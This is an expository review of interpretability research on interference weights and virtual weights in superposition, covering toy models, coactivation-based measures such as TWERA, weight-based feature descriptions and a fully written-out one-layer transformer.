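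Bricken and colleagues attribute the overlap to the tokens' other uses. The token "fr" can appear in a base64 string, but it also abbreviates "French", so the model may already give it a reasonable probability, and the base64 feature may only need to raise it slightly. If this is right, a small weight can be real, and a cut-off would delete it.

The identity toy doesn't reproduce this overlap, so Olah and colleagues built a harder one. They replaced the identity with a random matrix A, so that the target is

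y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where v is a constant bias of −0.1. The network now uses one matrix to compress the features and a separate one to expand them, because A need not be symmetric. In the run they show, 128 features share 16 dimensions and each is active on 30% of inputs. A consists of eight blocks, so features connect only within their own block, and only a tenth of the possible connections in a block exist. If the blocks are of equal size, A has about 205 real connections among 16,384 possible ones, with sizes anywhere between 0 and 1. After training, real and interference weights overlapped in size.

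Olah and colleagues had to adjust the toy model a good deal to get this result. They wanted the two kinds of weight to overlap, and they wanted two seeds to give a varied scatter plot rather than the same arrangement or two starkly different ones. They also wanted these properties to survive training to convergence, but didn't achieve this. The toy model shows that interference can produce the overlap seen in the base64 feature. It can't show that interference is the cause there, because the researchers chose the settings to obtain the resemblance.

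### Two definitions of interference

In a toy model, the researcher can use the matrix A to identify the unwanted weights. A trained language model has no such matrix, so Olah and colleagues propose two definitions that could in principle apply to any model.

The first compares each weight with its ideal value. Imagine giving every pair of features its own adjustable weight, free of the low-dimensional bottleneck, and training those weights for the same task. The result is the ideal weight, and interference is the difference:

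interference = observed weight − ideal weight

Under the second definition, a weight is real if removing it alone from the network raises the loss appreciably, and it is interference if the loss falls or barely changes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later adopted this definition. According to its introduction, the main difference is that the loss-based definition sorts whole weights into two classes, while under the definition based on ideal weights, interference is a hidden discrepancy that may be part of any weight.

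For example, compression might shrink a weight from its ideal value of 1 to 0.6. The weight then contains −0.4 of interference under the first definition, but is real under the second because removing it hurts performance.

The two definitions can also give different results for a weight that ought to be zero. In the pentagon, the ideal weight from B to A is 0, so all of the observed 0.309 is interference by the first definition. If we delete this weight but keep the bias of −0.309, A no longer fires wrongly when B and E are active. But when A and B are active, A's output falls from the correct 1 to 0.691, because the weight from B was cancelling the bias. If activations are uniform between 0 and 1, the harm outweighs the improvement on average, so the loss goes up. The weight is therefore slightly helpful by the loss-based measure, even though A and B are unrelated.

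With the longer directions that bring a lone feature back to 1, deleting the weight lowers the loss instead of raising it, even though the relation between A and B is the same. The effect of one weight on the loss depends on the biases and other weights, which training adjusted while that weight was in place.

Olah and colleagues say that interference would disappear if one trained the expanded model with a separate weight for every pair, but a footnote lists three reasons why this isn't strictly true. Features usually have slightly mixed meanings, so some interference can slightly lower the loss. If more than one matrix can change, training may create new superposition in the extra space. The expanded model may also learn connections that the original never had. Olah and colleagues suggest training a mask that can only switch off existing weights, with a small penalty for each weight it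 keeps.

### Cheaper measures

Both definitions require far too much memory or computation for a large model. With 10 million features there are 100 trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a full description may eventually need billions of features. Finding the ideal weights requires storing and training the weights for all the pairs at once. Measuring the loss effects takes less memory but requires a separate test for every weight.

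Olah and colleagues tried four substitutes for the loss effect that are easier to compute: the size of the weight, its average effect on the target (expected attribution), the same average with effects on strongly active targets counted more heavily, and how often the weight has any effect. They scored each one against the loss effect, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

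Olah and colleagues first used precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of the real weights that the measure selects. Suppose a network has 200 real weights and a measure selects 100 weights, of which 90 are real. The measure's precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. But if the 110 missing weights hardly affect the loss, the selection might still describe the network well. For this reason, they replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the loss effects of the selected weights. They found the comparison much more promising on this scale.

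Loss gain has an acknowledged weakness. It adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and doesn't test a network with all the rejected weights removed. If two weights do the same job, removing either may change nothing while removing both does damage. Each would then have a loss effect near zero, and a measure could reject both without lowering its score. The test also treats the loss effect as the truth, so a high score shows that a measure that takes little compute approximates the second definition, but not how well it recovers the ideal weights.

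The 0.0001 threshold also doesn't account for how rarely a connection matters. A connection that lowers the loss by 1 on one input in 100,000 has an average effect of 0.00001, so this rule would classify it as interference even if it is essential on that input.

### Weights that two connections share

If the compression is linear, it might be possible to calculate the ideal weights from the observed ones without these measures. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, offers methods for recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a short set of linear measurements. But Olah and colleagues now doubt the 2023 note's assumption that the compression is linear, meaning that each observed weight is a sum of contributions from ideal ones.

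In their counterexample, the network must multiply each of two features by 2 but has only one dimension to store both. Training puts the features in opposite directions, so the stored value is x₁ − x₂. A single weight of 2 is enough for both features, because the positive part of 2(x₁ − x₂) is 2x₁ when only the first is active, and the negative part is 2x₂ when only the second is.

Under the linear account, the first feature's ideal weight would add 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to the stored weight, and the second's would add 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2. The total would be 4, twice what the network needs. Olah and colleagues think the contributions may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. Treating the shared weight as a single unit would avoid the problem here. In their harder toy model, however, the connections only partly share weights and need different values, so it is unclear how to divide an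 observed weight among them.

### Whether researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as "essentially noise". They argue that a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned to do can probably ignore them, because training favors connections that lower the loss. Interference doesn't lower it, so training shouldn't build a strategy out of it. They therefore care most about the real weights for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They add that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny", that they aren't fully convinced of it, and that global analysis may depend on whether it's true.

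The network still multiplies by its interference weights on every input. They look harmless when averaged over ordinary data because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose an input where the effects of many of them add up.

In the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each feature receives 99 interference weights with a typical size of about 0.2. A disturbance of total length 0.1 applied to the feature itself raises its sum by 0.1. If an attacker instead spreads a disturbance of the same total length over the other 99 features and matches the sign of each weight, the sum rises by about 0.1 × √(99 × 0.2²), or 0.2, which is twice as much.

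Elhage and colleagues built attacks of this kind in 2022. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail) in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it.

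In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with stronger attacks on networks of the same size as the first interference toy. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs. Training networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition. The average interference weight was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

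In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the model robust reduces superposition, because they could not change its superposition directly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. The evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability therefore comes from toy models.

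Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make a more specific prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy model compresses the evidence for all classes through a narrow layer, then picks the class with the most evidence. They calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the attacks an ordinary search algorithm found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. They also report finding the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer added. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

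Their results also weaken the test with two random seeds. The share of attacks that transferred from one toy model to another rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the data partly determine these arrangements, so two networks trained on the same data may develop some of the same interference, and a weight that appears in both isn't necessarily real.

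The evidence on attacks narrows the argument. A researcher may be able to disregard a weight without affecting the loss on inputs like the training data, but a guarantee about every input, including inputs designed to cause failure, requires keeping that weight in the description.

### When features occur together

The claim that a network gains nothing from interference assumes the features are unrelated. In the pentagon, A's output was exactly right when its neighbour B was also active, because B's contribution cancelled the bias. If A and B usually occurred together, the interference between them would be an advantage.

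In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this with correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common ones such as prepositions, and trained the same kind of toy autoencoder to record which of them appear in a passage. Related words ended up in similar directions, and the twelve months formed a circle. The weight between "December" and "Christmas" helped the autoencoder use "December" to reconstruct "Christmas".

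In an extreme case, such a weight can supply half of a feature's output. Suppose two features are always active together, with equal strength, and share one dimension in which each has a squared length of 0.5. The weight between them is 0.5, so each feature supplies half of its own output and half of the other's. Removing that weight would halve both outputs.

Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mostly under strong compression or with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The arrangement needs smaller weights than storing each feature at full length. A ReLU still removes the remaining errors. In a simpler experiment with 12 features arranged in a cycle, the network used helpful overlaps when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used opposite pairs instead, and the ReLU had to remove the interference.

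The two definitions again give different results for these weights. Given unlimited room, the best way to record "Christmas" is to copy it from the input, so the ideal weight from "December" is zero and the whole observed weight is interference. Under the other definition, which uses the weight's effect on the loss, the weight is real. A researcher who wants to know how this particular network reconstructs "Christmas" needs to keep the weight, but would be wrong to conclude that the task itself requires a step from "December" to "Christmas".

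All of these toy models also begin with features that the researchers chose, so an odd weight between two features can't come from a badly identified one. In a language model it can, because a feature from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder may have a second meaning that appears only at low activation, and the odd weight may reflect that meaning. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, with low confidence throughout.

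In an appendix, Olah and colleagues also tried one toy model with related features. It has two sets of 100 features, and every input activates two features from one set and none from the other. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values. Features from different sets are never active together during training, so nothing in training keeps the weights between them small.

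## Which weights large models use on real text

Researchers can check a toy model's virtual weights against a list of correct ones. For a language model, which has no such list, they can run the model on a large amount of text and record which features are active on the same token. Even a large positive weight has had no effect on that text if the two features it connects are never active together.

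Ameisen and colleagues introduce the problem with a "Say a game name" feature from their 18-layer model. They ranked its connections by the size of the virtual weight. Two of the top connections made sense, one to another "Say a game name" feature and one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The ranking alone can't show whether these weights are interference or reflect a second meaning that isn't covered by a feature's label.

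### Large weights between features that are never active together

To find out whether the game feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their attribution graphs for addition prompts, with equal numbers from each layer. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features. They then searched about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data for tokens on which both ends of a weight were active.

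Most of the weights were small, and the smallest were rarely used. In many of the plotted size ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights joined features that were ever active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights were also unused, even above the 99.9999th percentile (the top one in a million). If the features came from the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, then 1,000 of them have roughly 10 billion connections, and about 10,000 of those lie above that percentile. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later describes this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original analysis is of the 18-layer model.

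Chance can explain the unused small weights. In the largest CLT, about 88 features are active on an average token, so the average feature is active on only about 1,300 tokens out of 150 million. If two such features were unrelated, we would expect both to be active on about 0.01 tokens, so roughly 99% of unrelated pairs would never coactivate. The sampled features were probably more common than average, since they had to appear in graphs for addition. The unused large weights are harder to explain. If a weight were large because the model needed it, its two features should be active together far more often than chance predicts.

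Ameisen and colleagues say this result suggests interference but does not prove it, because the sample may have missed the few tokens on which a connection matters. The analysis covered about 150 million tokens, while the largest CLT for this model was trained on about 3 billion. A pair of features that coactivates on average once in 500 million tokens would have about a 74% chance of never coactivating in the sample.

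Negative weights need separate treatment because a strong negative weight can keep two features from ever being active together. Large negative weights were common among all the connections but much rarer among the coactive ones. This difference would appear even in a model without interference.

The size of the feature dictionary probably affects the count as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become narrower as the CLT grew. A narrower feature is active on fewer tokens, so it has fewer chances to coactivate with other features. A larger dictionary could therefore have more unused weights even for the same underlying model.

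### Multiplying the weights by coactivation

One way to push unused weights down the ranking is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The simpler one is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

ERA = virtual weight × E[source activation × 1(target active)]

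E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(target active) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average contribution to the target along the residual stream, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero. It resembles an average over many attribution graphs, but excludes contributions that pass through attention heads.

The second measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

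TWERA = virtual weight × E[source activation × target activation] / E[target activation]

Take a dataset of 1,000 tokens and a target that has an activation of 3 on 100 of them and is inactive on the rest. Source A has an activation of 2 on 50 of those 100 tokens, and a virtual weight of 0.5. For ERA, the average of the source's activation where the target is active is 50 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For TWERA, the average product of the two activations is 50 × 2 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.3. The target's average activation is 100 × 3 / 1,000, which is also 0.3. Their ratio is 1, so TWERA is 0.5. (It equals the virtual weight only because these numbers happen to give a ratio of 1.)

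The table adds three more sources for the same target.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | At 2, on 50 of the target's 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | Never on the same token as the target | 0 | 0 |
| C | −5 | Often, and it silences the target every time | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.06 | At 10, on all 100 of the target's tokens | 0.06 | 0.6 |

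B's weight is eight times as large as A's, but B never contributes to the target, so the measures reduce that weight to zero, as intended.

Dividing by the target's average activation doesn't change how one target's sources rank, because they all share the same divisor, but it matters when comparing one source's targets. Suppose a second target is active on only 10 tokens, again with an activation of 3, and source A is active on 5 of them. ERA falls to 0.005 because the target is rare, while TWERA stays at 0.5.

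TWERA weights by the target's activation because features often have mixed meanings when they are only weakly active. In a variant of the example, the target has an activation of 3 on 50 tokens and 0.1 on another 50. One source is active on the strong tokens and another on the weak ones, each with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5. ERA is 0.05 for both sources, while TWERA is 0.97 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

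When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The new ranking kept the two sensible connections from the first ranking and removed many of the unrelated ones.

### What the coactivation measures miss

Source C in the table may be the most important input to its target, but both measures score it zero. Any filter based on features being active together has this problem. Ameisen and colleagues think it may be a deep one, because they need such a filter to remove interference but don't want it to remove inhibition too.

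The measures register inhibition that is too weak to silence the target, so a source's inhibition can stop counting when it gets stronger. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 6 and the source's weight is −5. With an activation of 1, the source lowers the target to 1, and its contribution of −5 enters the average. If the activation rises to 1.5, the source contributes −7.5 and silences the target, so that token adds nothing to the score.

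Complete suppression seems to matter in real models. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team found "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, as features for known people and for questions with known answers do. Some of the features that matter for a question about Michael Jordan are therefore inactive, and the team found them by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin". An explanation of why the model invents an answer would have to include these suppressed features. One possible way to account for suppression is to compare the target's activation with what it would be without the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for some weights in effectiveness, its successor to these measures.

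Source D shows the opposite fault. Its virtual weight is less than an eighth of A's, but it has the highest TWERA in the table because it is always strongly active when the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights but high TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA changes which connections seem important in ways that go beyond removing large interference weights.

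D's high score reflects a real contribution of 0.6 to the target on each of those tokens. But a source that is active on nearly every token will get a high score with many targets, so it tells a reader little about what distinguishes them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a few features of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They contributed on most of the inputs examined, and their activity was too dense to interpret easily. The paper suggests that they may compensate for errors elsewhere in the transcoder.

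Both measures also depend on the choice of text. If source A is active on 50 of the target's 100 tokens in news articles but only 10 of 100 in computer code, its TWERA is 0.5 for the articles and 0.1 for the code, while the virtual weight is 0.5 for both. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that this dependence on the dataset limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method.

The objection is correct, though it matters less for some purposes than for others. TWERA works well enough as a summary of which connections are active on a given body of text, but it can't serve as a global weight in the sense of a multiplier that holds on every input. A connection that matters only on inputs missing from the dataset, such as an unusual attempt to get around a model's safety training, would have a TWERA of zero. Someone who used the ranking to predict the model's behavior on such an input would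 miss the connection.

### Restricting the features to addition

The other remedy is to keep the virtual weights as they are but look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of two numbers between 0 and 99. They ran all 10,000 such problems as prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, they published the virtual weights between 2,931 features.

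Real connections are easier to identify among a smaller set of features. Suppose the interference weights into one target follow a bell curve, and one real weight is four standard deviations above their average. Among 10 million sources, we would expect about 320 interference weights to be larger than the real one. Among 2,931 sources, we would expect about 0.1. This calculation treats the interference weights as independent, which they aren't, but it shows why ranking connections by weight can reveal the real ones within one domain even when it fails over the whole dictionary.

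Features are also easier to interpret on addition problems. Researchers usually have to guess what a feature means from a sample of texts, but for addition they can plot its activation at the "=" sign for every pair of numbers in a 100-by-100 grid. This grid completely describes the feature within the domain. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on final digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

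With the features reduced in this way, most of the connections made sense given the grids of the two features they joined. Ameisen and colleagues sort the features into three main types. Add features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as its final digit. Lookup features respond to a particular combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features respond to properties of the answer. The virtual weights run from add features to lookup features and from lookup features to sum features. All three types also directly promote particular numbers in the output.

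The lookup features exist because any feature that goes from separate numbers to a sum in one linear step also responds to some wrong sums. A lookup feature avoids this by responding to only one combination of inputs. Suppose it receives 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active only if both are true, because either one alone gives it 1.

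A sum feature can then add up lookup features instead of numbers. Ten ordered pairs of final digits sum to a number ending in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3 and so on up to 9+6. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" can have a positive weight from a lookup feature for each pair and a threshold low enough that any one of them activates it. The 6+9 lookup feature would activate it for 36+59, and the 7+8 lookup feature would activate it for 27+48. Ameisen and colleagues found connections like these in the virtual weights, where features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6+9" features, "7+8" features and others.

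An attribution graph for 36+59 would contain only the first of those routes. The global weights contain all of them, along with a second path that the model uses in parallel. That path works with approximate sizes, and on 36+59 it activates features for sums of around 92. Features late in the network combine this estimate with the last digit, 5, to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers. Nikankin and colleagues had previously described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", and the virtual weights add how those heuristics are connected.

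The two models seem to do this in much the same way. The 18-layer model has less precise features than Claude 3.5 Haiku and gets 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

The addition circuit is probably the best example so far of readable global weights in a large language model, but "global" here means across 10,000 short prompts. A "6+9" feature may also be active in other kinds of text, where its strongest connections could lead to features outside the 2,931. Restricting the domain also doesn't remove interference between the remaining features. Two features that are each active on some addition prompts, but never on the same one, may still have a large weight between them.

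Ameisen and colleagues also mention a success outside arithmetic, from the companion paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to harmful requests in general, and the global weights into them come from many features for specific categories of harm. A graph of one refused prompt would normally show only the categories relevant to that prompt, so the global weights show more of what the general features detect. This result is less exact than the addition circuit, because nobody can list every harmful request or draw a complete grid for a feature that detects them. The team suspects that labels such as "harmful request" combine features with different roles at different depths of the network.

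### Guessing a feature's meaning without reading the text

A reader who knows what a feature responds to may notice only the connections that fit. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to rule this out with blind case studies. They picked eight or nine features at random (the paper gives both numbers) from a transcoder in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and tried to work out what each feature responded to without seeing any of the text that activated it. They could use any information from the weights alone. They could also look up a prompt by its index and calculate which features were active on it, but they could not read its tokens.

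In one study, feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of a prompt. Much of this came from two first-layer features at the same position. Looking up the tokens with the largest weights to these features showed that both responded to semicolons, so token 37 was probably a semicolon. The same method suggested that token 36 was a year, such as 1973 or 1967, and that token 31 was an opening bracket.

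Token 35 required a longer chain of global weights. A seventh-layer feature contributed from that position, and two of the first-layer features with the strongest virtual weights to it responded to surnames. One responded to Eastern European endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the other to English names such as Burnett and Hawkins. The seventh-layer feature therefore seemed to respond to surnames in general.

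The prompt now had an opening bracket, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside academic citations. A second prompt produced a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they then looked at the texts that activated feature 355 most strongly, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the first prompt they had analysed, among them.

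The method used activations and attention patterns from particular prompts to choose which features to look at, and global weights to work out what those features meant. Features in the first layer tend to respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active is almost the same as reading the prompt. For this reason, Dunefsky and colleagues carried out six of the studies without using any information about which first-layer features were active on a prompt.

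### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues also used weights to study a known behaviour. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues had already traced much of this behaviour to neurons in a late MLP layer, number 10 counting from 0. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced those neurons with transcoder features.

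Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the features in layer 10 whose activation varied most. They then computed the fixed weights from first-layer features to these features through one attention head in layer 9. The strongest weights came from features that had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. They had not entirely expected this, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

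The direct weights from the layer 10 features to the output completed the explanation. Each of the three features that varied most responded to a certain range of years, raising the scores of years after that range and lowering the scores of years before it.

Dunefsky and colleagues then tested how many features the behaviour needs. They switched off all but the most variable features or neurons in the layer and measured how strongly the model still favoured later years. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a few features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. That feature raised the score of every two-digit year by about the same amount, so it did not help separate later years from earlier ones. Without it, the transcoder worked well again but never quite matched the original model.

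The result depends on choosing features by their variance on these 100 prompts, so it also relies on a restricted domain. It still shows that the approach can work for weights that pass through an attention head, although these weights don't explain why the head attends to the first year. Dunefsky and colleagues list the small number of case studies as a limitation.

### Describing every feature from its weights

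Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated this kind of analysis and applied it to every transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature without running the model on a dataset or asking another language model to summarise examples. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if its weight is far larger than the others, and it works in three steps:

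1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding and keeps the outliers, which are tokens at least 4 standard deviations from the average for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other two models.
2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the list of candidates.
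3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the ones that activate the feature.

The third step is necessary because many connections pass the second by chance. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 22 features in each earlier layer would have weights more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance alone. A feature in layer 20 would therefore have more than 400 accidental connections before the third step.

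One feature in layer 20 of Gemma shows both the noise and a real connection. The feature responds to forms of the word "all", but its largest weights from tokens belong to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributes 8.91 to the feature, and a feature in layer 18 contributes 8.03. The layer 18 feature also responds to "all", and its largest token weights belong to "all", "All" and "ALL". WeightLens can therefore describe the layer 20 feature correctly through the layer 18 one, even though the direct token weights are useless for this.

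The weight from "Penh" misleads in a different way from weights between features that never coactivate. It affects the target feature's input whenever "Penh" appears in a text, but doesn't push the feature over its threshold. Counting coactivations with the target would still give this weight a value of zero.

After the third step, WeightLens had descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Most of the rest depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with descriptions was lowest in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position embeddings, which both models use but GPT-2 doesn't, may explain this.

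They then compared the descriptions with two sets that language models had written from text that activated each feature. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and the other from a method called MaxAct*. A language model helped score all the descriptions. The table gives averages over the ten Gemma layers they report, with roughly 250 features per layer.

| Score | What it measures | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
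|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new text written from the description activates the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the feature is more active on matching text than on other text | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | Whether the feature is active only on matching text | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

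WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity in all ten layers. Both results follow from the method. A token that activates a feature in isolation is a reliable example of what the feature responds to, but the feature may also respond to things in context that the method misses.

The third step also rejects some connections that may be real. One feature in layer 3 responds to code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and also to the word "receptor". It has a strong weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", which fits the first meaning. But those words don't activate the layer 3 feature without the surrounding code, so WeightLens keeps only "receptor". Golimblevskaia and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether such a connection is meaningful without looking at real inputs. Avoiding TWERA's dependence on a dataset limits them to describing features that respond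 to single tokens.

### Whether a readable connection is a true one

Most of this evidence relies on people judging whether a connection makes sense. A connection can seem sensible to them for reasons that have little to do with its weight.

Ameisen and colleagues take the clearer list that TWERA gives for the game feature as a sign that virtual weights contain useful information once the interference is removed. But coactivation statistics alone could have produced much of the improvement, because features for games, sports and players tend to be active in the same texts. Multiplying random numbers by coactivation would probably still put features related to games at the top of the list. Comparing the real ranking with one computed from shuffled weights would show how much the weights add. They must add something in this example, since the two connections that made the most sense were already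 among the largest before the weights were multiplied by coactivation.

Mistaken labels can also make a wrong explanation seem plausible. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from ordinary text, before drawing the grids, they made many mistakes. They labelled a "6+9" feature as one that detects sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next. With that label, its connection to the output "5" would have seemed reasonable, and the explanation would have left out the lookup step. They expect the problem to be much worse for something like refusal, where dozens of features may differ only slightly and there is no grid to correct the labels.

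A connection can also be real without being interpretable. The model may have learned something that researchers don't recognise, and some real weights in the toy models were as small as the interference around them. Keeping only the connections that make sense will produce a tidy diagram regardless of what the model is doing.

The blind case studies are better evidence because they test the interpretation. Dunefsky and colleagues committed to "semicolons in citations" before they saw the text, and the guess could easily have been wrong. The two-digit numbers are convincing for a similar reason, since weights that were just noise would rarely have picked them out of 50,000 tokens. In both cases, though, the researchers mainly predicted what activates a feature. The low faithfulness scores in *Circuit Insights* show that this is much easier to predict than the feature's effect on the output.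 Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for a change to one feature, and suggest changing whole groups of features or circuits instead.

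## Measuring what each weight does in a one-layer language model

Statistics about which features are active together show which connections a large model might be using on a body of text, but not whether those connections improve its predictions. One can test a particular weight by removing it and seeing whether the loss goes up, as Olah and colleagues did in their toy models. A large language model has far too many virtual weights to test this way, so Turner, Wu and Batson used a small model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer on real text, wrote out all of its virtual weights, and measured how they affect its predictions.

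### A model small enough to write out in full

The transformer has about 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its one layer contains four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, many of them fragments of words, and a text can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Turner and colleagues trained the model on about 98 million tokens of openly licensed English text and computer code.

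The model's loss is 3.38 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) per token on text outside its training data. Assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a loss of 8.32, so the whole network lowers the loss by about 4.94 nats per token.

The model has no normalisation, so it avoids the denominators that vary with the input and complicate virtual weights in most transformers. Each path between two components is a fixed product of matrices. The only steps that depend on the text are the attention patterns, the feature thresholds and the final softmax.

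A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. The other components need no interpretation because they are the input tokens and positions and the possible next tokens. Each position in a text enters the expanded model as two markers, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. With 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible places, there are 5,120 possible inputs. Six families of virtual weights connect the components. In the names of these families, "tokens" includes positions.

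| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The effect of the current token or position on the score of one possible next token, through the residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | The effect of one feature on the score of one possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | The effect of a token that one head attends to on the score of one possible next token | 83.9 million |
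| Tokens→Features | The effect of the current token or position on one feature | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | The effect of a token that one head attends to on one feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | The effect of a pair of tokens or positions on one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

There are 331,350,016 weights in total, about 115 times the number of parameters in the original model. They add no information, since they can all be computed from the original model's matrices and the transcoder's.

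The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP exactly. On each token, Turner and colleagues subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's, multiply the difference by the unembedding matrix, and add the result to the logits as a correction. The expanded model then gives exactly the same output as the original. However, the correction isn't part of any virtual weight, and none of the study's scores cover it, so the analysis leaves out whatever the MLP does that the 4,096 features miss. Nearly two thirds of the weights don't depend on the transcoder, because the Tokens→Logits, Tokens→OV→Logits and QK families come directly from the original matrices.

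### The wrong ending for "ACETYLCHOLINE"

The training text includes titles of academic papers, some in capitals, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in such a title. To finish the word, it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the score of every candidate. The direct path, which carries the current token and its position, contributes most to " Mrs". The attention path contributes most to "ely", even though the text so far is in capitals, and the MLP path contributes most to "ATION", which would make "ACETYLCHOLINATION". No path ranks "E" first, but "E" has the highest total score because it is the only candidate that gets a fairly high score from all three.

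In the direct path, the largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it moves probability towards a wrong token.

Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a misunderstood feature can't explain it. Superposition is a more likely cause, because the model must fit the vectors for 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens into 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues know of no earlier work that demonstrated a specific interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

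### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how far a weight moves the model's predictions, in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

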